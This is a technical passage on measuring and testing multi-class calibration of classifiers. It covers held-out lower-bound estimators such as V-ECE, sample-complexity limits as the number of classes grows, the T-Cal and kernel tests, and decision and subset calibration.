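Berta and colleagues (2025) fitted a temperature scaling map on the same validation data they scored it on. The map has only one parameter, so there is little room for overfitting. They wanted to know when to stop training, and found that the calibration error and the remaining loss reach their lowest points at different times. They recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then correcting the calibration. Temperature scaling is crude but good enough for that purpose. As a test of strong calibration, it measures only the errors that a temperature can correct.

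### A loss that depends on the prediction

The identity covers the squared and KL errors but not the L1 and L2 errors, which no fixed proper loss can produce. Berta and colleagues get around this in *V-ECE* by using a different loss at each prediction. The derivation above allows this because it compares f and g one prediction at a time.

Fix a prediction p and let D_p(z) be the distance from p to z, or any other convex function that is lowest at z = p and zero there. When the map reports z and the label is y, the loss is

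ℓ_p(z, y) = −D_p(z) − ∇D_p(z) · (y − z),

where ∇D_p is the slope of D_p, taken to be zero at the kink z = p. If the labels follow a distribution q, the expected loss is −[D_p(z) + ∇D_p(z) · (q − z)]. The bracket is the height at q of the tangent to D_p at z. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so the expected loss is at least −D_p(q), and reporting z = q achieves this. The loss is therefore proper. Reporting p itself always costs zero, so the most that a map can gain at p is D_p(r(p)), the distance we wanted to measure.

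For L1, the slope consists of signs, and the estimate simplifies to the average over held-out cases of

Σ_k sign(ĝ_k(f(x)) − f_k(x)) (y_k − f_k(x)).

This is the earlier strategy of buying tickets on underpriced classes and selling them on overpriced ones, using the fitted map to identify which are which. The estimate is the average profit on data that was not used to fit the map. For L2, the vector of stakes is ĝ(f(x)) − f(x) divided by its Euclidean length.

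The size of the map's correction doesn't affect the L1 or L2 estimate. The L1 estimate falls short of the true error only where the map moves a probability the wrong way or not at all. A wrong sign for class k lowers the estimate by twice the size of that class's residual, so mistakes matter little where the classifier is nearly right. The L2 estimate falls short by a fraction equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between the map's correction ĝ and the true residual r. The size of the correction does affect the estimate of the squared error, which falls short by the squared distance between ĝ and r.

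Take the last row of the six-row classifier, where the prediction is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the actual distribution is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The table gives the expected estimates at this prediction for four possible maps:

| Output of the map | L1 (true 0.200) | L2 (true 0.141) | Squared (true 0.020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), exactly right | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.020 |
| (0.58, 0.31, 0.11), correction too small | 0.200 | 0.122 | 0.005 |
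| (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), correction too large | 0.200 | 0.141 | −0.060 |
| (0.62, 0.28, 0.10), wrong direction | −0.200 | −0.141 | −0.009 |

The second map lowers class 1 and raises classes 2 and 3. The L1 term is −0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.8 if the label is class 1, and 1.2 if it is class 2 or class 3. Class 1 occurs half the time, so the average is 0.2. This is the exact error, even though the map made only a fifth of the needed correction to class 1 and wrongly raised class 3.

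The example also shows how noisy the estimate is. Each case contributes either −0.8 or 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1, so the average over 1,000 such cases has a standard error of about 0.03.

D_p can be any convex function of this kind, so the same construction can also weight errors in some classes more heavily or ignore distances below a chosen tolerance. For two classes, it can split the L1 error into overconfidence and underconfidence.

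### Choosing the map

Every held-out estimate is a lower bound in expectation, so the best map is the one that gives the largest estimates, and researchers can compare maps on real data without knowing the true error. Berta and colleagues compared four maps on 150 multi-class classifiers: temperature scaling, structured vector scaling, structured matrix scaling and a new one based on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The new map starts from temperature scaling and uses at most 100 trees to correct the remaining error. It gave the largest estimate on nearly half of the classifiers, and they made it the default in V-ECE. It takes about 2.5 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop.

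The comparison averaged over many classifiers. If someone tries several maps on a single classifier and reports the largest estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber, 2024) proposes assigning a risk to each estimator of the squared calibration error, which is another way to compare estimators without knowing the true error.

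### A benchmark with known errors

To measure how much of the error V-ECE recovers, Berta and colleagues needed realistic classifiers with known calibration functions. They took the predictions of eight kinds of model on 21 tabular datasets, giving 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, to predict the label from the prediction vector, using at least 8,000 cases outside the test set. They then replaced the test labels with new ones drawn from TabICLv2's output. That output is the calibration function for the new data, so the true error is known exactly. The test sets had 915 to 10,177 cases, and the median true L1 error was 0.057. Each estimator received only the predictions and the new labels, which were drawn three separate times.

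In the median case, V-ECE recovered 0.72 of the true L1 error, 0.71 of the L2 error and 0.30 of the squared error. It came out above the truth on 5 to 10% of draws, against 99% for the Dirichlet-kernel plug-in estimate. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures for V-ECE (0.70, 0.70 and 0.34, with at most 2% of draws above the truth) and sets them beside the alternatives:

| Estimate | Total L1 error of the estimates, relative to total true error | Median share of L1 recovered | Median share of squared error recovered | L1 draws above the truth |
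|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, boosted trees | 26% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 2% |
| V-ECE, structured matrix scaling | 37% | 0.64 | 0.25 | 2% |
| V-ECE, temperature scaling | 44% | 0.63 | 0.12 | 2% |
| V-ECE, Dirichlet kernel | 44% | 0.46 | 0.00 | 1% |
| Plug-in, Dirichlet kernel | 111% | 2.31 | 7.58 | 98% |

The last two rows use the same poor kernel regression, but their errors go in opposite directions. Using the regression to compute a distance typically gives an estimate more than twice the true L1 error, while scoring it on held-out labels gives one less than half the true error.

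The temperature-scaling row partly supports the claim that a rough map can be enough for L1, since a single parameter recovers 0.63 of the L1 error but only 0.12 of the squared error. Simple maps did as well as the boosted trees on L1 with two classes, and one of them was slightly more accurate, but the trees were clearly better with more classes, probably because the map has to get many signs right at each prediction.

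V-ECE also ranked the eight models on each dataset well, with rank correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with the true order for L1 and L2. The kernel plug-in ranked them less well, but its rankings were much more accurate than its error estimates, because inflating all eight estimates doesn't necessarily change their order.

Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark depends on TabICLv2. TabICLv2's estimation noise becomes part of the "true" calibration function, which may make it rougher and harder to recover than a real one. V-ECE might therefore recover more in practice than it did here. The benchmark contains no image or text classifiers, and patterns of miscalibration may differ in other kinds of model and data. Many of the two-class models were also nearly calibrated, and every estimator is least accurate on such models.

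### What a one-sided estimate can certify

A downward bias is easier to accept because some bias is unavoidable for L1. Berta and colleagues show this with a two-class model that always outputs ½. If class 1 has the true frequency θ, the error in its probability is |θ − ½|. The probability of any sequence of n labels is a polynomial in θ, so the expected value of any estimator is too. The function |θ − ½| has a kink at ½, which no polynomial has, so no estimator can be unbiased for every θ. The squared error (θ − ½)² is a polynomial, which is why the debiased estimates for squared distance could work.

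The lower bound holds on average, and a single estimate can still exceed the truth by chance. To certify a minimum amount of miscalibration, one has to subtract a margin for noise. Suppose we fit the map on one data set and evaluate it on n separate cases. Given the prediction, the possible values of each L1 term span a range of at most 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded terms, then implies with 95% confidence that the average L1 error over the test predictions is at least

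estimate − √(6/n).

The margin is about 0.024 for 10,000 cases and 0.077 for 1,000. With 1,000 cases, an estimate equal to the benchmark's median error of 0.057 would be smaller than the margin, so this bound could not establish that the classifier has any calibration error. The bound covers the worst case, and a margin based on the observed spread would be smaller for a confident classifier.

A V-ECE estimate is negative when the map does worse on fresh data than the original predictions. Berta and colleagues report zero in that case, which is always closer to the truth because the true error cannot be negative. This raises the average estimate, so it may no longer be a lower bound in expectation, but on average it can exceed the true error by no more than the estimate's standard deviation.

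A low estimate is much weaker evidence of calibration than a high estimate is of miscalibration. The six-row classifier has an L1 error of 0.2, but with unlimited data the best temperature or matrix map leaves its predictions unchanged, so the estimate would be zero. Trees that split on several entries of the vector can separate the six predictions and recover the whole error. An estimate close to zero therefore shows only that a particular kind of map, fitted on a particular amount of data, barely changed the predictions. Someone could make a classifier look calibrated by choosing a weak map, so a reported estimate means little without the kind of map and the sample size.

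The estimate also cannot show that a classifier meets a limit. If a hospital requires an L1 error below 0.05, a V-ECE value of 0.03 does not show that its classifier meets the requirement. Dividing by the benchmark's median share of 0.72 suggests an error of about 0.04, but the share varied between classifiers and may be different for the hospital's.

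## How the number of classes limits every test

Most of the methods so far struggle when there are many classes, and no method can avoid this problem entirely. In the paper that posed the "cat or dog" problem, Gopalan and colleagues prove that any test that reliably separates strongly calibrated classifiers from those far from calibration needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes.

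### Two worlds that look alike

For each input, a classifier with 20 classes might give probability 0.1 to ten classes and zero to the other ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, and this classifier outputs each of the resulting vectors equally often.

In a calibrated world, each case's label is drawn independently from its predicted probability vector. In a fixed-label world, one label is drawn from each vector and assigned to every case with that vector. At every prediction in the fixed-label world, a class with a predicted probability of 0.1 occurs every time, so the classifier's L1 error is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

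A tester who has seen no vector twice can't tell which world the data come from, because in both worlds the label of a new vector is a random draw from that vector. Only a repeated vector can make a difference. Among n cases there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the two cases in a pair share a vector with probability 1/184,756. The chance of any repeat is therefore at most

n(n−1) / (2 × 184,756),

and the probability that a test accepts the classifier can't differ between the worlds by more than this. Gopalan and colleagues ask a test to be right with probability at least 2/3 in each world, so its acceptance probabilities must differ by at least 1/3. That takes at least 352 cases.

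This is the birthday paradox, in which repeats start to appear once the number of draws is around the square root of the number of possibilities. With 20 classes, the number of cases needed is modest. The same construction with 40 classes, 20 of them with probability 0.05 each, has about 1.4 × 10^11 possible vectors and needs about 300,000 cases. With 60 classes, it needs about 280 million.

### Why the vectors must lie far apart

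To produce a large miscalibration, the argument so far needs prediction vectors that are far apart, and the number of classes determines how many of these fit into the simplex. With two classes, a fixed-label world could use a million different predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. But that classifier would be very close to a calibrated one, because moving all its predictions to about 0.505 would average out the fixed labels. Its lower distance to calibration, which Gopalan and colleagues use to measure miscalibration, would therefore be small.

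They choose the vectors greedily. Starting with none, they keep adding a vector whose L1 distance is at least ε from every vector chosen so far and at least 1/3 from every corner, until no such vector is left. At that point, balls of radius ε around the chosen vectors and balls of radius 1/3 around the corners cover the whole simplex. A ball of radius ε covers at most a fraction (2ε)^(K−1) of the simplex, so if V is the set of chosen vectors and |V| is their number,

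|V| (2ε)^(K−1) + K (2/3)^(K−1) ≥ 1.

From eight classes on, the corner term is below one half, and therefore

|V| ≥ ½ (1/(2ε))^(K−1).

The proof next shows that the fixed-label classifier on these vectors is far from calibrated. A bettor who knew the fixed labels could buy a ticket on the right label at each vector. No chosen vector gives any class a probability above 5/6, because it would then be too close to a corner, so each ticket earns at least 1/6. Neighbouring vectors may need different tickets, but they are at least ε apart, so a bettor who scales the stakes down to ε/2 can change them gradually between vectors. This gives a smooth betting strategy with an average profit of at least ε/12.

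A classifier close to calibration cannot allow such a profit. On calibrated predictions the strategy would earn nothing, and because it is smooth, moving the predictions slightly changes its profit only slightly. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the profit is at most four times the distance to calibration, so the fixed-label classifier is at a distance of at least ε/48. Combining this with the birthday argument gives the theorem. For some constant c, and whenever K is large enough, any test that accepts every strongly calibrated classifier and rejects every classifier at distance α or more, each with probability at least 2/3, needs

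n ≥ (c/α)^((K−1)/2)

samples.

The theorem does not give a value for c, but following the steps above leads to about 1/96. The minimum sample sizes are then:

| Distance to calibration (L1) | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 10^50 |

With ten classes, the theorem rules out very little unless the distance is tiny, but with a hundred, it rules out testing altogether at these distances. The proof gives only lower bounds, so the true requirements may be higher.

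### What the bound covers

Estimating the distance is at least as hard as answering this yes-or-no question, so it also needs exponentially many samples. So does estimating any measure within polynomial factors of the distance, including the multi-class version of the smooth calibration error, which allows all smooth test functions. The distance is much easier to estimate for two classes. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), Qiao showed that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient for the empirical estimate of the two-class distance to converge.

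The bound still holds for the standard error measures. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) cite it as the obstacle in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error*, and they recalibrate with polynomially many samples only by using an error measure that gives less weight to rare predictions.

But this is a worst-case bound. It rules out a test that works for *every* classifier, and the counterexample is a classifier that spreads its predictions evenly over an enormous number of well-separated vectors. A classifier with only 50 different outputs is easy to test even if it has 1,000 classes, because each output soon repeats. Trained networks lie somewhere in between. Most predictions of the ResNet-50 that Gupta and Ramdas examined had a confidence of at least 0.9, so they could not belong to V, where no probability exceeds 5/6. The fixed labels are also artificial, because they make the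 label distribution change completely from one vector to the next. If similar predictions have similar label distributions, a tester can learn from near-repeats as well as exact repeats.

### Why continuity is not enough

Unlike the distance to calibration, the average error counts errors in full even when they cancel between neighbouring predictions. It is therefore impossible to test for without some assumption about the calibration function, even with two classes. Lee and colleagues prove this for residuals that are continuous but otherwise unrestricted.

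They start from a calibrated two-class predictor whose outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then add a wave to the calibration function between 1/4 and 3/4:

r(p) = p + √(p(1−p)/3) · sin(2πi(p − 1/4)).

The whole number i sets the frequency of the wave, and the L1 error is at least 0.1 for every i. A tester who knew i could easily find the error by putting the bin edges where the wave crosses zero. But i could be any number from 1 to M, and testing for one frequency doesn't help detect another.

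To show that the data are uninformative, Lee and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if i is random with how probable they are under calibration. When the predictor is calibrated, this ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of

((13/12)^n − 1) / M.

For any n, a large enough M makes the variance negligible. The ratio is then almost always close to 1, so the data barely help to distinguish the two explanations. With 1,000 cases, M has to be far above 10^34. This requires extremely fast waves, but a continuous function can have them. Any test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore miss some predictor of this kind at least 95% of the time, however many cases it uses. Ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of classifiers at random would work as well.

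This goes further than the result of Kumar and colleagues about fixed bins, because here no method succeeds, with or without bins.

### Counting close pairs

Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the residual is Hölder smooth. If the smoothness s is at most 1, moving the prediction by a distance t changes each entry of the residual by at most a constant times t^s, which is the Lipschitz condition when s = 1. If s is above 1, the residual's derivatives must also be smooth.

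Under this assumption, they find the smallest error that a test can reliably detect from n cases. It is proportional to

n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)).

They prove both that a binned test achieves this rate and that no test can improve on it.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the residual has size ε and keeps changing direction, so that errors cancel over longer distances. A residual of smoothness s needs a distance of about ε^(1/s) to rise from zero to ε. The simplex has K−1 dimensions, so it contains about ε^(−(K−1)/s) regions of that width. Two cases are informative about each other only if they fall into the same region, and among n cases there are roughly n²ε^((K−1)/s) such pairs, ignoring constants. The product of the errors in each pair averages about ε², but its noise does not shrink with ε. Averaging out that noise takes about 1/ε⁴ pairs. Setting the number of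 pairs equal to 1/ε⁴ and solving for n gives

n ≈ ε^(−2 − (K−1)/(2s)),

which is the same rate written the other way round.

The calculation also relates this result to the exponential bound. In the fixed-label world, a vector's label is fully predictable once that vector has appeared, so a test needs only a few repeated vectors to reach a decision. When the residual is small and smooth, each close pair provides little information, so a test needs many more pairs. In both cases the number of regions grows exponentially with K, and a test needs about the square root of that number of samples to get any close pairs.

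Halving the smallest detectable error multiplies the required data by 4 × 2^((K−1)/(2s)). The factor of four is the usual cost of doubling the precision of an average. The rest comes from the number of classes:

| Classes | Data needed to halve the error, s = 1 | Data needed to halve the error, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 16 times | 8 times |
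| 10 | about 90 times | 19 times |
| 100 | 3 × 10^15 times | 10^8 times |

So a smoother residual helps a great deal, but no one can observe from the data how smooth it is.

The rate also leaves out a constant that depends on K, the smoothness and the distribution of the predictions, so it doesn't give the detectable error for a particular test set or show how much larger that error is with ten classes than with three. The proof that the binned test achieves the rate assumes that the predictions have a density on the simplex that is bounded above and away from zero. Confident networks don't satisfy this assumption because their outputs cluster in the corners. This clustering creates more pairs of nearby predictions, so a test on a real network may detect smaller errors than the rate suggests.

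Lee and colleagues sketch an argument that smoothness is a reasonable assumption for image networks. If every image has one definite label, r_k(p) is the share of images with prediction p that belong to class k. This share should change smoothly with p if the network is differentiable and each class's region of image space has well-behaved boundaries. They admit that the condition on the boundaries is essentially impossible to verify. They expect smoothness to fail badly for decision trees and random forests trained on discrete features, because the outputs of these models jump.

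### A test at several scales

Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, uses their debiased bin statistic. The best number of divisions per dimension is n^(2/(4s+K−1)), rounded down. With 10,000 cases and s = 1, this gives 21 divisions for three classes and 4 for ten. For 100 classes it gives 1, so the whole simplex is a single bin, and the test compares only the average prediction with the overall class frequencies. Two divisions become the best choice for 100 classes only at about 3 × 10^15 cases.

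Since s is unknown, the adaptive version of T-Cal repeats the test at several scales, with 2, 4, 8 and more divisions per dimension. It rejects calibration if any of these tests rejects. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it divides the 5% equally among the tests. Trying several scales weakens the test only slightly, reducing the effective sample size in the rate from n to n/√(log n). With 10,000 cases, the adaptive test uses 12 scales for three classes, 3 for ten and just 1 for 100, where even that scale leaves almost every bin empty.

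The smoothness of the residual affects only the chance of detecting miscalibration. False alarms are controlled however rough the residual is, so a rejection is always valid evidence of miscalibration.

Lee and colleagues give an explicit threshold for rejection, but it is very cautious, so they recommend finding the threshold by simulation. For three classes, 10,000 cases and 21 divisions, the squared error has to reach about 0.04, twice the error of the six-row classifier. If the predictions are spread evenly, a calibrated classifier's squared error exceeds about 0.002 only 5% of the time.

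The T-Cal paper also describes a second test with the same rate. It splits the data in half, keeps the real labels in one half, and draws new labels from the predictions in the other. Then, for each class, it compares where in the simplex the predictions with that label lie. If the classifier is calibrated, the two sets of predictions come from the same distribution. Testing calibration thus means comparing two distributions in K−1 dimensions, which statisticians have long known gets harder as the dimension grows. In simulations, this test had much less power than T-Cal because splitting the data wastes part of it.

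### The experiments used two classes

Although the theory covers whole vectors, none of the experiments with T-Cal tested calibration of the whole vector. The simulations had two classes. For the image networks, Lee and colleagues kept only the highest probability and recorded whether the predicted class was right, so those experiments tested confidence calibration.

They tested three networks on each of three image collections, before and after recalibrating the confidences with five different methods:

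| Images | Networks | Before recalibration | Not rejected after recalibration | Test cases after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, VGG-19 | all rejected | 2 of 15 | 8,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-v2, ResNet-56, ShuffleNet-v2 | all rejected | 7 of 15 | 8,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161, ResNet-152, EfficientNet-b7 | all rejected | 3 of 15 | 40,000 |

Two of the five methods produce only a limited set of confidence values, so a simpler test based on the binomial distribution replaced T-Cal for those two.

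Strong calibration implies confidence calibration, so rejecting confidence calibration also rejects strong calibration. None of the nine original networks is strongly calibrated, unless some of the rejections are false alarms. The 12 non-rejections do not show that the whole vector is calibrated, because those tests examined only the highest probability.

The results also show that the usual binned error is a poor predictor of a test's outcome. For DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, the binned error was 0.62% after polynomial scaling and 0.63% after isotonic regression, but T-Cal rejected only the isotonic version. On CIFAR-10, after isotonic regression, T-Cal rejected a ResNet-50 with an error of 0.62% but not a VGG-19 with an error of 1.13%.

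### Why kernel tests do not escape

Kernel tests seem to escape this limit, because Widmann and colleagues' bounds on the chance error of a kernel estimate do not depend on the number of classes. For a fixed tolerance, 1,000 cases give as reliable an estimate of the squared kernel error with 1,000 classes as with two.

The explanation is that a terrible classifier can have a minute kernel error. Return to the fixed-label world with 20 classes. For two cases with different vectors, the inner product of their errors averages zero over the random choice of fixed labels, so on average only pairs with the same vector contribute to the squared kernel error. Such pairs make up one in 184,756, and each contributes 0.9, the squared length of the error. The squared kernel error is therefore about

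0.9 / 184,756 ≈ 0.000005,

although the L1 error is 1.8. In general, it is close to 1 divided by the number of vectors, so it shrinks exponentially as the number of classes grows.

An estimate with a tolerance of 0.01 cannot detect an error of 0.000005. With the distribution-free bound for the unbiased estimators, rejecting calibration at the 5% level on an estimate that small would take about two trillion cases. A quadratic test with a very narrow kernel needs far fewer, because it gives weight only to pairs of cases that share a vector, which also reduces the noise. The number it needs grows roughly as the square root of the number of vectors. The birthday argument rules out slower growth, but this is still exponential in K.

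The quadratic test detected both miscalibrated ten-class models from only 250 predictions because their residuals are simple functions of the prediction. The model with too many class 1 labels has the residual ½(e_1 − p), where e_1 is the corner for class 1. The model with uniform labels has the residual u − p, where u gives every class a probability of 0.1. Both residuals change linearly across the simplex, so even fairly distant predictions have similar errors, and the test does not need nearly identical predictions. This result shows that ten classes are no obstacle when the miscalibration follows a broad pattern, but it does not show whether the test would detect errors that change direction over short distances.

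### Is strong calibration infeasible at four or five classes?

Gupta and Ramdas claim that strong calibration is infeasible to achieve or verify with four or five classes. They cite Vaicenavicius and colleagues for this but don't prove it. In an appendix, they argue that when binning is used with more classes, either some bins become too large for the recalibrated predictions to be informative, or the number of bins and the amount of data needed grow exponentially. They expect binning to work reasonably well only up to about five classes.

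This is a fair rule of thumb for binning. With 10,000 examples and four divisions per dimension, the earlier bound for a classifier recalibrated by binning puts the expected total variation error at no more than 0.07 for four classes and 0.16 for five. But the bound rises steadily with the number of classes, without a threshold at four or five. The exponential lower bound doesn't give a threshold there either, because its exponent is only 2 at five classes and the volume argument in its proof works only from eight classes up.

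A classifier that always reports the class frequencies is strongly calibrated for any number of classes. As the number of classes grows, it becomes hard to achieve strong calibration while keeping the predictions informative, though how hard depends greatly on where the predictions lie. Sierpinski binning, described in Gupta and Ramdas's appendix, gives each class a bin for predictions in which its probability exceeds one half, subdivides those bins and leaves the middle of the simplex whole. At the second level, this takes only 111 bins for ten classes. The undivided middle bin takes up 98% of the volume of the simplex, but the predictions of a network that is usually confident will rarely fall in it.

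Verifying calibration can mean catching a classifier that is not calibrated or certifying that its average error is small. The first is often manageable with ten classes, since the quadratic kernel test of Widmann and colleagues rejected every network they tried on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The second is impossible even with two classes if the tester assumes only that the residual is continuous. The number of classes matters most between these extremes, when the tester assumes some smoothness and wants to exclude errors above a given size.

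### When a test does not reject

Lee and colleagues stress that failing to reject calibration doesn't mean accepting it. Their tables use "accept" only as shorthand for a lack of significant evidence against calibration. They suggest that people may then use the classifier as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. They add that anyone who wants more assurance can collect more data or test other calibration requirements. Anyone who runs several tests would have to correct for the higher chance of a false alarm.

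With a large enough test set, a calibration test will detect even a harmless error, so Lee and colleagues also give a version of their test that tolerates a small amount of miscalibration. The tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, at the same rate as the smallest detectable error. A rejection then means that the error is larger than the tolerance, but a non-rejection is as hard to interpret as before.

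The value of a non-rejection depends on which errors the test would probably have caught. A simulation can estimate this by keeping the classifier's predictions, drawing labels from a deliberately distorted version of them, and counting how often the test rejects. The result applies only to the kind of distortion simulated. With 250 cases, a good test will nearly always catch a broad excess of one class. But in the fixed-label world with 20 classes, the chance that any vector appears twice among 250 cases is less than 17%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore rejects that classifier at most 22% of the time, averaged over the possible fixed labels, even though all its predictions are badly wrong.

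## Weaker requirements that replace strong calibration

Most evaluations check only the highest probability or one class at a time. Lane describes confidence calibration as the most common form because some classifiers report a probability only for the predicted class. Gupta and Ramdas give the technical reason that confidence, top-label and class-wise calibration each reduce to yes-or-no claims, such as "class 3 has probability 0.2", so any method for two-class models can be applied to them. Strong calibration conditions on the whole probability vector and does not reduce to such claims.

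Since 2021, several groups have looked for requirements that need less data than strong calibration but still provide guarantees for people who act on the predictions. Each requirement uses a different restricted set of test functions to check for patterns in label minus prediction, and provides a different guarantee.

### Decision calibration

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* starts from the idea that a difference between predictions matters only if it could change a decision. Suppose a user chooses among m actions, and ℓ(a, y) is the loss from action a when the label is y. Let Ŷ be a label drawn at random from the prediction f(X). The classifier is decision calibrated for m actions if

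E[ℓ(δ(f(X)), Ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(f(X)), Y)]

for every loss ℓ with m actions and every rule δ that would be optimal under some loss with m actions, not necessarily ℓ itself. Users can compute the left side before they see any outcomes. The right side is the loss they actually suffer.

This preserves both parts of strong calibration's guarantee, but only against rules of this kind. Users know their average loss in advance, and none of these rules does better than taking the action that looks best.

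Every such rule cuts the simplex into m regions, one for each action. The boundaries are flat, since the expected loss of an action is linear in the prediction. The equation holds for every ℓ only if the average prediction matches the class frequencies within each region. If the losses for each action form a vector of length at most 1, the largest possible gap is the maximum, over all such partitions, of

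Σ_a ‖E[(f(X) − Y) 1{δ(f(X)) = a}]‖.

The six-row classifier from earlier sections fails even with two actions. Its predictions form a hexagon in the simplex, and the residuals alternate in direction around it. A straight cut can leave one residual uncancelled on each side, which gives an error of 0.047. The error rises to 0.094 with three actions and 0.141 with four. The four-action error equals the classifier's full L2 error because three of the regions can isolate rows 2, 3 and 6, whose residuals all point the same way.

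*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* proves that strong calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for all losses, with any number of actions. If the equations hold exactly, two actions are already enough. When the classifier has finitely many outputs, a flat cut can separate an outermost prediction from all the rest, so its residual must be zero. The same argument then applies to the predictions that remain, and so on inwards. (For continuous outputs, the Cramér–Wold theorem gives the same result.)

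So the requirement is weaker only because it tolerates small errors, but a classifier within that tolerance can still be far from strongly calibrated. In the previous section's fixed-label world with 20 classes, the L1 error is 1.8, yet the two-action error is at most a few hundredths for nearly every choice of fixed labels, because residuals in random directions mostly cancel on either side of any hyperplane.

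Decision calibration is weaker than strong calibration, but the difference may not matter to a user with one particular loss and m actions. The user can group predictions into regions that share a best action, then replace every prediction in a region with the region's average. Decision calibration makes that average equal to the class frequencies in the region, so the new classifier is strongly calibrated and has at most m different outputs. The average also stays inside its region, so the best action does not change. The same decision-calibrated classifier can be converted this way for every user with m actions, but the result depends on the loss.

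Checking the requirement to within ε takes a number of samples polynomial in m, K and 1/ε, because we only need to estimate the average residuals in regions with flat boundaries, and these regions form a fairly simple family.

The experiments used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images in seven categories, and a DenseNet that was about 90% accurate. For one loss function that compared treatment with no treatment, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss computed from the predicted probabilities. After recalibration the two almost matched. On 500 random loss functions with three actions, the average and worst gaps both fell below those of Dirichlet calibration within about five rounds. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the method still reduced the gap, though by less and with more overfitting, and Dirichlet calibration did far worse.

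As with strong calibration, the guarantee holds only on average and only for rules that use the prediction alone. Testing 500 random losses also cannot show that the gap is small for the worst possible loss.

### The auditing loop

The recalibration method belongs to a general scheme that Gopalan and colleagues analyse in their paper on multi-class calibration. The scheme centres on an auditor, which must return a function w with an average profit of at least β whenever some test function in the chosen class has an average profit above α. w may come from outside the class, but its entries must lie between −1 and 1.

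A profitable w also shows how to correct the classifier. We replace f(X) with f(X) + ηw(f(X)) and, if the result lies outside the simplex, move it to the nearest point inside. The expected squared loss changes by at most

−2η E[w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] + η² E‖w(f(X))‖² ≤ −2ηβ + η²K.

Moving the prediction back to the simplex cannot undo the reduction in loss, because the one-hot label lies in the simplex and the move brings the prediction closer to it. With a step of η = β/K, each correction lowers the squared loss by at least β²/K. The loss starts at no more than 2 and cannot go below zero, so the loop stops after at most 2K/β² corrections. When it stops, the error for the chosen class is at most α.

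The condition on the squared loss usually rules out the constant prediction of the overall class frequencies, which would pass every audit.

For the six-row classifier, suppose the auditor returns a strategy that sells class 1 and buys class 2 in row 3 only. It earns 0.2 there and 0.033 on average across all rows. The prescribed step moves the prediction from (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to about (0.289, 0.111, 0.6), a ninth of the way to the actual distribution. The small step size is why the bound on the number of corrections is so large, at 8,000 for ten classes and β = 0.05. The method in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* instead shifts the predictions in each region by their whole average residual and needs on the order of m/ε² rounds.

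An auditor with a smaller β slows the loop without changing the final guarantee, while one with a larger α leaves larger errors uncorrected. With real data, reusing the same examples can make the classifier look better calibrated than it is, because each correction depends on what earlier audits found. Using fresh data in every round would solve this but require more examples.

### Why auditing decisions is hard

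*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* presents decision calibration as efficient, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that its main theorem bounds the number of samples but not the running time. They prove that, under a standard assumption, no auditor for decision calibration runs in time polynomial in K, even with two actions.

The proof shows that an auditor could solve a known hard problem, learning halfspaces under noise. In that problem, each point x has a label z of 1 or −1, and the learner looks for a flat cut that predicts z better than chance although no cut fits all the data. To use an auditor for this, place the points in the simplex and turn each one into the prediction

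x/3 + (1/3, 1/3, 0, ..., 0).

The construction then adds z/3 to the first entry of this vector, subtracts z/3 from the second, and draws the class label from the result. Given z, the label minus the prediction averages (z/3, −z/3, 0, ..., 0), so a betting strategy can make money only if it carries information about z. An auditor that finds such a strategy has learned to predict the noisy labels.

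A classifier can have a decision calibration error close to 1/3 while no polynomial-time auditor reliably finds a profit above even a tiny threshold, such as 1/K³. This result assumes that no fast algorithm can recognise that random systems of parity equations are far from solvable.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much easier to audit. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* replaces the sharp cuts with gradual ones and searches by gradient descent, which worked in its experiments. But the search may miss violations, so finding none does not prove that there are none.

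### Every group of classes at once

Gopalan and colleagues propose a requirement that an auditor can check in polynomial time, provided the tolerance is fixed. It addresses the "cat or dog" problem, in which class-wise calibration does not make the sum of two probabilities right. For a group T of classes, let f_T(X) be the sum of their predicted probabilities, and let Y_T be 1 if the label is in T and 0 otherwise. The subset smooth calibration error is the largest value, over all groups T and all allowed functions φ, of

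E[φ(f_T(X)) (Y_T − f_T(X))].

As in the two-class smooth calibration error, each allowed function φ takes values between −1 and 1 and changes only gradually. If the error is small, every group T has a calibrated two-class predictor whose outputs are close to f_T(X). In the four-class example with cats and dogs, the predicted probability of "cat or dog" is wrong by 0.2 in every row, but the smooth error for that group is only 0.02 because φ cannot change quickly between neighbouring predictions.

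With three classes, this requirement asks for nothing beyond class-wise calibration, so the six-row classifier has a subset smooth error of zero.

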